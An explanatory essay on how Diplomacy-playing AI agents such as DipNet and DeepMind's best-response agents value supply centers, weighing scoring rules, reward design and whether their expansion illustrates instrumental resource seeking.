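# Supply Centers as Resource and Score: What Diplomacy-Playing AI Shows About Resource Seeking

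## How does Diplomacy make a supply center both a resource and the score?

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game set among the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Allan Calhamer devised it in 1954 and released it in 1959. It has no dice or cards. Players negotiate, write orders for their armies and fleets in secret, and then reveal them all at once. Researchers have written programs to play it since the 1980s, for a long time without much success. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues presented DipNet, a neural network that learned from more than 150,000 human games and easily beat the older programs. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Brown, Dinan and colleagues, describes CICERO, which also negotiates with human players in ordinary English.

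Thirty-four places on the Diplomacy map are supply centers (centers, for short). Each center that a player owns permits that player one army or fleet, and a player who owns 18 of them wins outright. A program that plays well therefore tends to end up with a large part of Europe, which resembles what some people expect of capable AI systems, that they will gather resources whatever their purpose is. Researchers describe centers both as resources and as the score. Paquette and colleagues write of agents that "acquire resources through a mix of teamwork and betrayal", while Brown and colleagues give each player's goal as control of as many centers as possible. Both descriptions are accurate, so it is hard to tell whether a program captured a center for the resource or for the score.

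### Orders, support and the need for allies

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Each player runs one of them, and the random assignment of powers is the only element of chance in the game. The map has 75 provinces, each of which is inland, coastal or sea. Armies move on land, and fleets move at sea and along coasts. Every power begins with three home centers and a unit (an army or a fleet) on each, except Russia, which has four. That accounts for 22 centers. The other 12, including Belgium and Portugal, start neutral.

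On each turn a unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring province, or support another unit; a fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the current official edition, gives all units equal strength and allows only one in each province. An attacker therefore needs support to win a contested province. If two unsupported units try to enter the same empty province, both stay where they were, which players call a standoff or a bounce. A supporting unit gives up its own move and adds one to the strength of the unit it helps, but only if it could have moved into the contested province itself.

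*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a French attempt to move an army from Paris into Burgundy, an empty province that borders Munich, where Germany has an army.

| Orders | French strength | German strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris moves to Burgundy; Munich holds | 1 | none | The French army enters Burgundy |
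| Paris and Munich both move to Burgundy | 1 | 1 | Standoff; neither army moves |
| The same, and a French army in Marseilles supports Paris | 2 | 1 | The French army enters Burgundy |
| The same, and an Italian army in Piedmont attacks Marseilles | 1 | 1 | Standoff; neither army moves |

Even a failed attack on a supporting unit normally cancels its support, so Italy doesn't have to capture Marseilles. The exception is an attack from the province the support is aimed at, which has to drive the supporting unit out. Germany has only one army in reach, so it keeps France out of Burgundy only because Italy uses an order to help.

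Germany could bring up a second army, and France a third. But an attacker has to be strictly stronger than the defender, so two neighbors with three units each can hold each other off for a long time. A power that commits all its units to one border leaves its other borders open to the remaining five players. Brown and colleagues note that standoffs often leave players unable to make progress without an agreement or a temporary alliance. Anthony and colleagues make the stronger claim that the game's design rules out winning without help from others. That claim is best read as applying to players of comparable skill, since the rules don't stop one strong player from beating six weak ones.

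One power can help another through cross-power support, an order for its unit to assist the other power's unit. The recipient cannot refuse it. In the sample game in Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the previous edition, a Turkish army in Bulgaria attacks Rumania in spring 1902 with support from a fleet in the Black Sea. The attack fails, two against three, because two armies support the Russian fleet in Rumania. Turkey tries again in the fall, and this time a Turkish army also attacks Sevastopol, which cancels one Russian support. Austria's army in Vienna attacks Galicia, which cancels the other, and its army in Serbia supports the Turkish advance, so Rumania falls. Without the Austrian orders, the count would have been two against two, and the Russian fleet would have stayed.

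Players arrange such things in conversations of up to 30 minutes before the first turn and up to 15 minutes before each later one. They may talk in private and say whatever they like, and nothing they say or sign binds them. Renegade Game Studios includes a lie in one of the diagrams that teach movement. The Russian player has promised to move an army out of Prussia but orders it to hold, so a German army bound for Prussia and the German fleet behind it can't move.

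Players call an attack on someone who had reason to expect cooperation a *stab*. The rules make stabs tempting because orders are secret and simultaneous. A trusting neighbor finds out only when it is too late to respond, and has probably sent its units to another border. But Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* point out to beginners that no player starts with the power to eliminate another, and that a player who lies all the time eventually runs out of allies. A winner still has to overtake its allies at some point, because only one power can own 18 centers.

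Much of the AI research uses *no-press* Diplomacy, which bans the private messages that players can freely send in *full-press* Diplomacy. Players can still signal through their orders. Paquette and colleagues observe, for instance, that an unrequested support order can serve as a proposal of alliance.

### The yearly cycle

Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. In each, players give orders and then retreat any units that an attack has driven out. In winter, they adjust the size of their forces. A supply center changes owner only after the fall turn, and only if another power's unit is on it then. The new owner keeps the center, even if its unit leaves, until another power's unit ends a fall turn there.

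In the sample game from Wizards of the Coast, France's army in Marseilles moves to Spain, a neutral center, in spring 1901. In the fall it moves to Portugal, also neutral. France gains Portugal but not Spain, because the army only passed through Spain in the spring. France now has four centers and three units, so it may build one more unit.

A power may build new units only in its original home centers. It must still own the center, and the center must be empty because a province can hold only one unit. If Italy held Marseilles and a French unit stood in Brest, France could build only one unit, in Paris, even if it was entitled to more. Because of the restriction to home centers, a French player who has conquered half of Russia still has to raise new armies in Paris, Brest or Marseilles and march them across the continent. A power that has lost all its home centers can keep fighting with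 its existing units if it owns enough centers elsewhere to support them, but it cannot build until it retakes a home center.

In the sample game, Marseilles is open because an Italian army and a French army returning from Burgundy both tried to enter it that fall and blocked each other. France builds a fleet there, which blocks the Italian army when it attacks Marseilles in spring and fall of 1902. Meanwhile, the army in Portugal moves back to Spain and stays through the fall, giving France control of Spain. France now has five centers and builds an army in Paris.

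In this loop, gaining Portugal allowed a new fleet, the fleet guarded Marseilles while the army that had taken Portugal captured Spain, and gaining Spain allowed another army. Having more units also allows faster growth. Ownership changes once a year and a unit can occupy only one province, so each unit can add at most one center a year. A power with three units can therefore gain at most three centers a year, while a power with eight can gain up to eight and can put more support behind any single attack.

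Losing centers also reduces a power's units, which makes its remaining centers harder to defend. By the end of 1901 Russia has six centers and six units. In fall 1902 it loses Rumania to Turkey and St. Petersburg to England. The fleet in Rumania has nowhere to retreat and is disbanded, which leaves Russia with five units and four centers. Russia must disband one more unit and gives up its army in Galicia. It also has one fewer place to build, since St. Petersburg was a home center.

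Building is optional. A player may decline a unit it has earned, usually for diplomatic reasons, according to Renegade Game Studios. A neighbor might see a new fleet as a threat, for example. *Gaining and Losing Units*, part of an online guide to the rules, describes "playing short" as a way to put off choosing between an army and a fleet and deciding where to place it. A center without a unit still counts in full toward the 18. A power whose home centers are all occupied also gets credit for its extra centers, though it can't add units for now.

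### Eighteen centers, and what slows a leader down

In the opening years, a power can grow without taking centers from other powers, because some centers are neutral. These soon run out, and in the sample game all 12 have owners by the end of 1902. After that, a power can gain a center only by capturing another power's, which usually shifts the balance of forces between them by two, since the captor gains a unit and the victim loses one.

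The first power to get ahead often can't turn its lead into an easy win, because the other players can see the board too. Paquette and colleagues describe it as fairly common for the remaining players to join forces against a leader and push the game to a draw, and about 60 percent of the human games they collected ended in a draw. An extra center brings a unit but may also turn other players against its owner, so a sensible player sometimes gives up a center or declines to build a unit.

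An outright win, or *solo*, requires 18 centers at the end of a fall turn, a bare majority of the 34. A power that started with three needs 15 more. Without a solo, the surviving players can agree to share a draw. The 2023 rules also allow games with a fixed limit of turns or hours, which the player with the most centers wins. When nobody solos, tournaments and researchers divide the points using different formulas, and the choice of formula affects how much an additional center is worth.

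### Final and instrumental value

Philosophers say that something has *final value* for an agent that wants it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* for an agent that wants it because it helps to bring about something else. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some instrumental values are nearly universal. As Bostrom (2012) formulates it in *The Superintelligent Will*, certain instrumental values would help an agent to succeed across "a wide range of final goals" and in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, the preservation of one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. In one of his examples, an agent that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi places no final value on matter or energy, but could use both, without any obvious limit, to build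 more computers. Other philosophers dispute how far the thesis holds, and Bostrom himself adds a qualification that bears on Diplomacy, which is that agents competing with others of similar power may find that acquiring more resources is not worthwhile.

The distinction is easy to apply in some cases. Burgundy has only instrumental value. It is not a supply center, and a player wants it only because it borders Paris, Marseilles, Munich and Belgium, which are. The center that brings a power to 18 matters only because it wins the game, which ends before that center can support a new unit. Nearly every other capture resembles Portugal in 1901, which gave France a fleet and also moved it from three centers to four. A player who cared only about the fleet would have written the same order as one who cared only about the count.

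## How much of a center's value is score, and how much is the unit it supports?

How much of a center's value comes from score and how much from the unit it supports depends on the scoring rule and the number of turns left. Every common rule gives a solo winner all or most of the points, but the rules differ in how they score games in which nobody reaches 18 centers.

### Scoring a game that nobody wins

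Let $C_i$ be the number of centers player $i$ owns at the end, and $n$ the number of surviving players. If all 34 centers have owners and nobody has soloed, player $i$ gets the following share of the points.

| Rule | Player $i$'s share without a solo |
|---|---|
| Solo only | $0$ |
| Draw-size | $1/n$ |
| Proportional | $C_i/34$ |
| Sum-of-squares | $C_i^2/\sum_j C_j^2$ |

Under solo-only scoring, a draw is worth nothing. In *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (2019), a forum thread on the playing site webDiplomacy, David E. Cohen argues for a ranking of this kind, in which players advance only by winning.

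Draw-size scoring comes from the official rules, under which all players with pieces still on the board share equally in a draw. Players have argued about this for decades. Calhamer's *Objectives Other Than Winning* describes a "Win Only" school, which holds that a player who can't win should try to draw, and a "Strong Second" school, which wants to rate other performances as well. Norman's *Scoring Draws* concludes that the word "equally" should not be in the rule. He came to this view after some tournament games without a time limit, in one of which he had swept across the northern half of the board as England.

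Proportional scoring is the simplest way to reward a larger share of the map. Paquette and colleagues used it for drawn games in part of DipNet's training reward. The North American Diplomacy Federation's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024), for the 2025 world championship, also uses it, giving each survivor 10 points per center, but splits another 60 points equally among the survivors and gives a sole leader a bonus of two points per center. A solo earns 400 points.

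AI researchers mostly use sum-of-squares scoring, from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) to *DipLLM* (2025). Brown and colleagues used it for CICERO, in games that stopped at the end of 1908. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues point out in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) that webDiplomacy offers both draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring, and that both divide a fixed total of points, so one player's gain is always a loss for others. Seven equally good players will average one seventh of the total each, or about 14.3 percent, which is the baseline for judging an agent's score.

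### One position under each rule

Suppose four players survive to the last turn of the game, with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centers, and nobody will build again. The table shows the leader's result if no centers change hands, if the leader takes one from the 10-center player, and if it takes one from the 4-center player. In the last column, the leader and the 10-center player eliminate the weakest player together, with the leader taking one center and the 10-center player taking three.

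| Rule | No change (12, 10, 8, 4) | One from the 10-center player (13, 9, 8, 4) | One from the 4-center player (13, 10, 8, 3) | Weakest player eliminated (13, 13, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Draw-size | 25% | 25% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Proportional | 35.3% | 38.2% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Sum-of-squares | 44.4% | 51.2% | 49.4% | 42.0% |
| World DipCon 2025 | 159 points | 171 points | 171 points | 150 points |

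With draw-size scoring, the leader's 13th center is worth nothing in itself. Eliminating the weakest player adds 8.3 percentage points to each remaining player's share, including the 8-center player, who took no part in the elimination. With proportional scoring, a center adds 2.9 points to the share of the player who takes it, no matter who loses it.

Under sum-of-squares, the leader starts with 144/324 of the pot. Taking one center from the 10-center player raises that to 169/330, but taking it from the 4-center player raises it only to 169/342. The denominator includes the other players' squares, whose sum falls further when the strongest of them loses a center. In the last column, the leader gains a center but loses 2.4 points because its partner gains three centers. An agent with a draw-size reward would have good reason to propose that joint attack, while one with a sum-of-squares reward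 would have good reason to refuse it. The leader also loses points under World DipCon scoring, since a tie for first place cancels the bonus.

Players disagree about whether sum-of-squares rewards the right things. In the 2019 thread, captainmeme defends it, arguing that the score should depend on the whole board because a player who hopes to solo needs the opposition to stay divided. *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series on a player's blog, is also fairly favorable but objects that the rule exaggerates small gaps. In the position above, the leader has 1.2 times as many centers as its nearest rival and 1.44 times as many points. In *Moderate scoring systems*, a 2022 webDiplomacy thread, a player called Theodoric makes a more damaging complaint. He found that strong players in his first sum-of-squares game had a huge incentive to fight over centers that wouldn't help them solo or secure a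 draw. If he is right, the rule itself creates some of the desire for territory that an observer sees in such a game.

He proposed proportional scoring instead, with the whole pot still going to a solo winner. Without that last condition, a strong player could profit by helping a rival to win. Other members of the forum recall that webDiplomacy's former rule, points-per-supply-center, split draws equally and divided the pot by center count only when somebody soloed. Under that rule, the 10-center player would get 25 percent from a four-way draw, but 12/34, or 35.3 percent, if it helped the leader to 18 centers and finished with 12 itself. The site dropped the rule because players so often helped rivals to win.

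Mukobi and colleagues also consider a game that ends after a fixed number of turns and scores each player by, say, the square root of its center count. Each extra center then adds less than the one before. A player with four centers would gain 0.24 by taking a fifth and lose 0.27 by dropping to three, so an even chance of either would lower its expected score. Mukobi and colleagues expect that players might occupy the neutral centers and then stay where they are until near the end. They did not run such games, but their conjecture suggests that attaching points to centers need not produce constant fighting over them, and that how the formula converts centers into points also matters.

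### The unit's share of the value

The table leaves out the unit that a new center supports. To include it, let $V(c,u)$ be the final score a player can expect with $c$ centers and $u$ units, other things being equal. A capture followed by a build changes that expectation by

$$V(c+1,u+1)-V(c,u)=[V(c+1,u)-V(c,u)]+[V(c+1,u+1)-V(c+1,u)].$$

The first bracket is what the player gains by owning the center, and the second is what the player gains by adding the unit. A player who declines to build in winter gets only the first gain. The second may be negative if a new fleet would alarm a neighbor.

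The split is imperfect. A player who loses a center usually loses a unit too, which helps the captor even if the captor builds nothing. This benefit falls in the first bracket, though it isn't score. Taking the 13th center from the 10-center player may therefore be worth much more than 6.8 points if several years remain. Losing the unit could expose the victim's other centers to the captor, or it could let a third player take them first. The scoring formula gives the full value of a capture only on the last turn.

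With a fixed end date, the unit's share of a center's value shrinks as the game goes on, so an early capture is valuable mostly for the unit it supports. Suppose the last turn is fall 1908 and France captures Portugal in fall 1901. The fleet France builds that winter has seven more falls to play and could in principle take a center in each. It will take far fewer, since most units spend much of their time guarding something or supporting others. But Portugal itself can add only one center to the final count, and will add none if France loses it before the end.

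A center captured in fall 1907 supports a unit for only one more year, so where the player can build that unit is critical. An army built in Paris that winter can reach Burgundy in spring and attack Munich in the fall, but it can't reach Berlin, one province further, before the game ends. The new army may still be useful at home if it frees another army to advance. A center captured in fall 1908 adds only to the score, because the game ends before a new unit could move.

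A lack of space to build has a similar effect earlier in the game. If French units occupy Paris, Brest and Marseilles when France captures Munich, the extra unit has to wait until at least the following winter, which is too late if the capture came in 1907. Two captures that change the score equally can therefore differ in what they add to a player's forces, depending on whether a home center such as Brest is empty.

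Tournament players know how the end date changes the value of a center. Agar, in *The National Diplomacy Championship Finals 1995*, writes that tournament games usually have an agreed final year, such as 1908 or 1910, and that outright victories are rare. *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* recommends giving no player credit for more than 18 centers. It describes players with a certain win who delayed the end of a game to look for more centers, or arranged with another player to take five or six on the last move. The extra centers were not needed to win and could not support further conquest. This is one person's recollection, but it is about as clear a case as the game offers of taking centers purely for the score.

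The final round of World DipCon 2025 ended at a time between 1:30 and 3:30 in the afternoon that only the tournament directors knew in advance. A game still in progress then was scored as it stood after the last completed fall turn. A player in such a game can't be sure that any given fall is the last, so a new unit or an ally might still be useful the next year.

### Tools for winning and parts of winning

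Under solo-only scoring, a player who finishes with 17 centers gets nothing, but the first 17 are still part of a win, because winning means owning 18 at once. They are a *constitutive means*, something that serves a goal by being part of it, as the first act is part of a performance of a play. A fleet serves a goal without being part of it. The French fleet in Marseilles helped France gain Spain, but France would still have owned Spain if it had then lost the fleet.

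A center can also be a tool for winning. Suppose France holds Portugal until 1905, uses the extra fleet to take several other centers, and then loses Portugal but wins with 18 others. Portugal helped France win but wasn't one of the 18 centers it won with. If France had instead kept Portugal to the end and never built a unit for it, Portugal would only have counted toward the 18. Most centers in a winning position serve both purposes. Any 18 of the 34 centers are enough to win, so a player can't know in 1901 which role Portugal will play.

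The scoring rule affects how much of a center's value is score. With proportional scoring, 17 centers are worth half the points, and each center counts whether or not the player reaches 18. With draw-size scoring, a player who survives with one center scores the same as one who survives with 17. The other 16 centers may have helped the player to survive, eliminate somebody or threaten a solo, but they don't add to the score themselves. Sum-of-squares scoring gives credit for every center, at a rate that depends on the other players' totals. A player with 17 centers gets 50 percent if a single rival holds the other 17, and about 85.5 percent if six rivals share them as evenly as possible. An 18th center raises either figure to 100 percent.

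A webDiplomacy player called Peregrine Falcon drew nearly the same distinction in the 2019 thread. He argued that keeping the board divided is a means to a solo, but that sum-of-squares scoring makes it an end in itself. He thought a player who wants to solo already has enough reason to keep the other powers small and numerous.

One could reply that a high sum-of-squares share is at least a good sign that a player is close to winning. nopunin10did (2019), in *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, tested this on 179 games from another site, PlayDiplomacy, where all rated games used draw-size scoring at the time. The leader's final sum-of-squares share was strongly associated with whether the game had ended in a solo, but the number of eliminated players was not. The first result is partly circular, as nopunin10did concedes, because a solo winner has at least 18 centers and so tends to have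 a high share by definition. A fairer test would check whether shares from the middle of each game predict a later solo. The second result is more informative, since it gives no support to the idea that players who eliminate others for a larger share of the draw are also getting closer to a win.

### Assets that no rule scores

Forty-one of the map's 75 provinces contain no supply center, and a player who holds one of them at the end gets nothing for it under any of these rules. Burgundy and the English Channel are two examples. A fleet in the Channel can attack London, Brest or Belgium, or support an attack on them, and England and France often compete for it from the first turn. A player sends a fleet there to take a center next, protect one or keep the other player out. A program may make the same move because it has worked out the advantage or because human players usually make it.

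The placement of units doesn't score either. Two players with eight centers and eight units each have equal scores under every rule, even if one has its armies massed on a weak border and the other has them stuck behind its own lines. Placement can matter more than numbers. Peregrine Falcon mentions a player with one center whose unit is vital to stopping a solo, an outright win by one player. If its two rivals have 17 and 16 centers, sum-of-squares gives that player 1/546 of the pot and draw-size scoring gives it a third, but neither figure measures the unit's role in preventing the solo. Keeping a home center empty is a smaller advantage that also doesn't score. A player gets credit for owning Brest, but not for leaving it vacant so a new fleet can be built there.

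The most valuable unscored asset may be an ally's trust. If France can rely on Germany to stay out of Burgundy, it can send the army that would have guarded the border to Spain or Italy, so a reliable promise is worth roughly as much as an extra unit. Trust also loses value as a known end date approaches, because an ally attacked on the last turn can't retaliate in that game, whereas one attacked in 1903 may stay hostile for years. The World DipCon rules protect trust by keeping the first three formal votes on ending a game secret. When a vote fails, the players learn only that it failed, so a player who hopes to take more centers from an ally can vote to play on without warning the ally.

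## Did the first learned agents take centers because each one was rewarded?

Before Diplomacy programs learned from data, their programmers wrote them to pursue centers. GreedyBot, one of the opponents that Paquette and colleagues used to test DipNet, tries to conquer whichever centers lie next to its units. It can't support an attack, so a single defending unit can stop it.

DumbBot plays better, and its code shows how it values a province. David Norman, who programmed it, writes in *The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) Project* that it is only 1,200 lines long. *Optimizing a Diplomacy Bot Using Genetic Algorithms* (de Jonge, 2010) reconstructs its strategy from the code. The bot scores every province and usually sends each unit to the best one within reach. The attack value of a center held by another power is $x^2+4x+16$, where $x$ is the number of centers that power owns.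 This gives 37 for an owner with three centers and 156 for an owner with ten. Strong powers grow faster, so the bot prefers to take centers from them. It values its own centers by the size of the strongest power that could attack them.

A province without a center has an attack value of zero. Burgundy gets a score only because the bot also adds up the values of each province and its neighbors, divides the sum by five, and repeats this to spread the values further across the map. In spring this averaged value has ten times the weight of the province's own value, and in fall the weights are reversed. De Jonge connects the switch to the rule that centers change owner only after the fall turn. DumbBot therefore treats Burgundy as a means of reaching Munich, but only because its programmer wrote the formula that way. The bot does not predict other players' orders or consider what a move will lead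 to on later turns, including the army that Munich would support.

Jason van Hal's Albert, the strongest program before DipNet, does forecast. In *About the AI*, he says Albert repeatedly looks for each power's best orders and adjusts the probability that the power will choose them. Paquette and colleagues say that Albert builds alliances and trust even without messages. All of these bots go after centers because a person wrote rules that make them do so, not because anyone rewarded them.

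### DipNet first copied people

DipNet learned in two stages, and the first involved no reward for centers. The network learned to predict what a human player ordered next, given the position and the orders from the last movement phase. A rule for choosing orders is called a *policy*, and one learned this way is an *imitation policy*. On games that Paquette and colleagues set aside for testing, DipNet predicted 61.3 percent of individual orders correctly when it could see the player's actual orders for the preceding units. It predicted a power's complete set of orders correctly 23.5 percent of the time.

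The imitation agent takes Portugal in 1901 if human players in similar positions usually did. Those players wanted to win or score well, so the agent copies moves made for those goals, though it was not trained on any score. We can learn a good deal from its expansion about how people play Diplomacy, but very little about whether a learning system would come to seek territory by itself.

The agent also copied alliances without the conversations that led to them. Of the 156,468 games in the collection, 105,266 were full-press games with the messages removed. If Germany had agreed over several messages to support a French attack, the training data included only the support order.

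### What the self-play reward adds up to

In the second stage, DipNet trained through *self-play*, controlling all seven powers and learning from the results. Paquette and colleagues used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a method that makes an order more likely if the results are better than predicted by a *value function*, a learned estimate of future reward. Training began from the imitation policy and ran for about a million steps.

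The reward was the average of two parts. The local part gave a power one point for each center it gained and took away one point for each center it lost. The final part gave 34 points to the winner of a solo. In a draw, it divided the 34 points among the powers in proportion to their centers.

Let $C_0$ be the number of centers a power starts with, $C_t$ its number after step $t$, $C_T$ its number at the end, and $F$ the final part of its reward. Without discounting (a common practice of giving less weight to later rewards), the total is

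$$R=\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(C_t-C_{t-1})+F\right]=\frac{1}{2}\left[C_T-C_0+F\right].$$

The sum collapses because every gain that a later loss reverses cancels out. If all 34 centers have owners at the time of a draw, $F$ equals $C_T$, so

$$R=C_T-\frac{C_0}{2}.$$

Suppose France starts with three centers, captures nine, loses two and finishes with ten in a draw. The local part is $9-2=7$, the final part is 10, and the average is 8.5. An eleventh center would make it 9.5. The starting number is fixed, so in a draw the whole reward is the final center count minus a constant. In such a game, DipNet received half a point when it captured a center and another half at the end if it still held that center.

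With discounting, the agent does slightly better by holding a center for a while than by never having it. If the discount factor is 0.99 per step, for example, a center that a power gains at step 10 and loses at step 20 adds about 0.09 to the local part, instead of nothing.

The local part of the reward is there to speed up learning. A game can go on for many years after an agent captures Portugal, which makes it hard to tell from the final result whether the capture helped. A point given immediately is a much clearer signal. But it also means that the self-play agent didn't have to discover that centers are useful, because the reward would have favored taking a center even if it supported no unit.

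The self-play version of DipNet was rewarded for every center, but the reward may not be why it took them. The agent was already taking centers when self-play began, because it had copied people who did. To separate the effects of reward and imitation, we would need to compare how many centers the agent took before and after self-play, preferably with a second agent trained on a different reward. Paquette and colleagues report wins, survival and support orders instead.

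### What self-play changed

They tested the agents in games with one copy of one agent and six copies of another.

| One agent | Six opponents | Solo wins by the one | Eliminations of the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation DipNet | GreedyBot | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation DipNet | DumbBot | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Imitation DipNet | Albert | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Albert | Imitation DipNet | 5.8% | 81.3% |
| Imitation DipNet | Self-play DipNet | 6.2% | 52.1% |
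| Self-play DipNet | Imitation DipNet | 14.0% | 39.6% |

GreedyBot, which only chases centers, also won none of its 1,000 games against six imitation agents and was eliminated in more than 90% of them. Chasing centers is a poor way to gain them when units don't support each other.

Self-play seems to have helped slightly. The self-play agent won more often among six imitation agents than the imitation agent did among six self-play agents. In a separate tournament with mixed opponents, however, the imitation agent was rated 28.1 and the self-play agent 27.4, a difference that Paquette and colleagues don't consider significant.

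The larger change was in how the agents helped each other. For each type of game, the last column of the table below gives the share of support orders that went to another power's unit, multiplied by the share of those orders that were effective. A support order was effective if the attack or defense would have failed without it.

| Games | Supports given to another power | Effective share of those | Effective cross-power supports per 1,000 supports |
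|---|---|---|---|
| Human, full-press | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34 |
| Human, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| Imitation DipNet | 7.4% | 10.2% | 7.5 |
| Self-play DipNet | 9.1% | 5.3% | 4.8 |

After self-play, the agent offered support to other powers more often, but the support made a difference about half as often. Paquette and colleagues compare this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Similar simple learning methods also tend not to learn to cooperate in that game.

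People playing without messages gave other powers more effective help per 1,000 supports than the imitation agent did. A smaller share of their cross-power supports was effective (7.7 percent, against the agent's 10.2 percent), but they supported other powers about twice as often. Conversation made a much bigger difference. Full-press players offered cross-power support about as often as no-press players, but their support was three times as likely to be effective.

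The imitation agent made some use of past behavior. A version that saw the board but not the last movement orders gave effective support in 7.5 percent of cases, compared with 10.2 percent for the full agent. Knowing who recently helped or attacked whom may make it easier to choose a partner, although the difference could also come from better prediction of orders in general.

None of these figures measures an alliance directly. France and Germany can cooperate for years by keeping their armies out of Burgundy, without any support orders between them. If France supports a German attack as insurance and the attack would have succeeded anyway, the support counts as ineffective. But an effective support may be a one-time favor to an enemy's enemy. The percentages also don't show whether the same two powers kept helping each other or whether one later attacked the other.

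The decline also cannot be attributed to the reward for centers. Two powers can both gain centers from a third, so partnerships can still be useful to an agent rewarded for its center count. Self-play also replaced human-like opponents with copies of a changing agent, and Paquette and colleagues had no second self-play agent with a different reward for comparison.

### Sampled best response

Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind got much larger gains from self-play with a method they call best response policy iteration. A *best response* is the policy that gives a player the highest expected score against given opponents. Nobody can calculate one exactly in Diplomacy, where the seven players can combine their orders in about $10^{22}$ ways on the first turn alone. Their method approximates a best response one turn at a time, using a policy network to generate candidate orders and a value network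 to evaluate the resulting positions.

For each power on each turn, the program takes the following steps.

1. It samples orders for the other six powers. During training it did this twice.
2. It samples 16 possible sets of orders for the power itself, the candidates.
3. It combines each candidate with each sample of the others' orders and works out the resulting position from the rules.
4. The value network estimates the power's final score from each of those positions.
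5. The program averages the estimates for each candidate and plays the candidate with the highest average.

If $b_1,\dots,b_B$ are the sampled orders of the other powers, $T(s,(c,b_k))$ is the position that follows when the power plays candidate $c$ in position $s$, and $v$ is the value network's estimate, the score of a candidate is

$$\hat{Q}(c)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}v\big(T(s,(c,b_k))\big).$$

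As an example with made-up estimates, suppose France has two candidate sets of orders in spring 1901. In the first, the army in Paris moves to Burgundy with support from Marseilles. In the second, it makes the same move without support, and the army in Marseilles moves to Spain.

| French candidate | Germany holds in Munich | Germany moves to Burgundy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgundy with support | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
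| Burgundy without support, and Spain | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.175 |

The program chooses the second candidate. If both samples had contained the German move to Burgundy, it would have chosen the first. The program tests all candidates against the same samples, so none can look better just because its opposition was weaker.

France gets no reward for moving an army into Spain, and wouldn't own Spain until the fall. The army goes there because the value network estimates a higher final score for France with an army there than without one. That estimate may reflect the center, the extra unit, the army's position or all of these.

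After many such games, the policy network learns to predict the orders the program chose, and the value network learns to predict the results. The improved networks then play the next round of games. In the simplest version, each round responds to the latest policy, so the agents may cycle, each beating the last without becoming stronger overall. Another version, FPPI-2, draws the opponents' orders from all earlier rounds, so an agent has to do well against all its earlier policies. It still uses the newest value network, and takes half its candidate orders from the newest policy and half from the policy that imitates humans.

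A single FPPI-2 agent among six copies of imitation DipNet averaged a score of 19.4 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for an equal player, while a single DipNet among six FPPI-2 agents scored 0.8 percent. Against six copies of DipNet's self-play version, FPPI-2 scored 32.5 percent. Another version, FPPI-1, did better than FPPI-2 against imitation DipNet, scoring 26.4 percent, but did worse against the newer agents. Specialized opponents could find weaknesses in all of these agents, and the most successful opponent reached a win rate of 48 percent. Mukobi and colleagues later turned FPPI-2 into such an opponent for a different version of the game.

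Anthony and colleagues also compared how agents treated their neighbors over the first ten years of self-play games. They counted two powers as in conflict if either moved into a province the other's unit occupied or a center the other owned, or helped someone else do so. Training made conflict more common among powers within reach of each other. Agents gave less support to other powers' units that were holding, and much more to those that were moving. The link between conflict on one turn and conflict on the next stayed about as strong as before training.

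One would expect more joint attacks and less peace from agents that cooperate in order to expand. But a strong link between one turn and the next can come from long wars as well as long friendships. The researchers counted a support for a move as successful if the other power ordered that move, whether or not it needed the support, so these results can't be compared directly with DipNet's 5.3 percent.

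### Did the count matter below 18?

The expansion of these agents would have been better evidence about resource seeking if they had been rewarded only for winning. An agent with 10 centers would then gain nothing from an eleventh unless it helped the agent win or ended up among the 18 needed to win. Anthony and colleagues seem at first to have used nearly such a reward. They gave 1 for a solo win and nothing for captures, and they contrast this with DipNet's reward of one point per center.

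Their appendix describes an exception. The agents could not agree to a draw, so the researchers ended games at random. From the second year on, each unfinished game had a 5 percent chance per year of ending in a draw, and each power then received a reward equal to its share of all owned centers. A power with 10 of 34 centers received 0.29, and one with 11 received 0.32, so the number of centers affected the reward even below the 18 needed to win.

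The table compares the two rewards for a power that starts with three centers, again ignoring discounting and assuming that every center has an owner at the end.

| End of the game | DipNet, local part | DipNet, final part | DipNet, average | Best response agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw with 3 centers | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| Draw with 10 centers | 7 | 10 | 8.5 | 0.29 |
| Draw with 17 centers | 14 | 17 | 15.5 | 0.50 |
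| Solo with 18 centers | 15 | 34 | 24.5 | 1 |
| 10 centers, another power solos | 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Elimination | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The DeepMind reward puts more weight on winning. Going from a draw with 17 centers to a solo win with 18 is worth as much as 17 ordinary centers, compared with nine for DipNet. If another power wins, DipNet gets half a point for every center it has gained, while the DeepMind agents get nothing. When no power wins, though, both rewards rise steadily with the number of centers.

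The random ending also makes the number of centers matter throughout the game. If $s_k$ is a power's share of the centers at the $k$th date on which a draw can happen, and nobody is going to win, its expected reward is

$$\sum_{k\ge 1}0.05\,(0.95)^{k-1}s_k.$$

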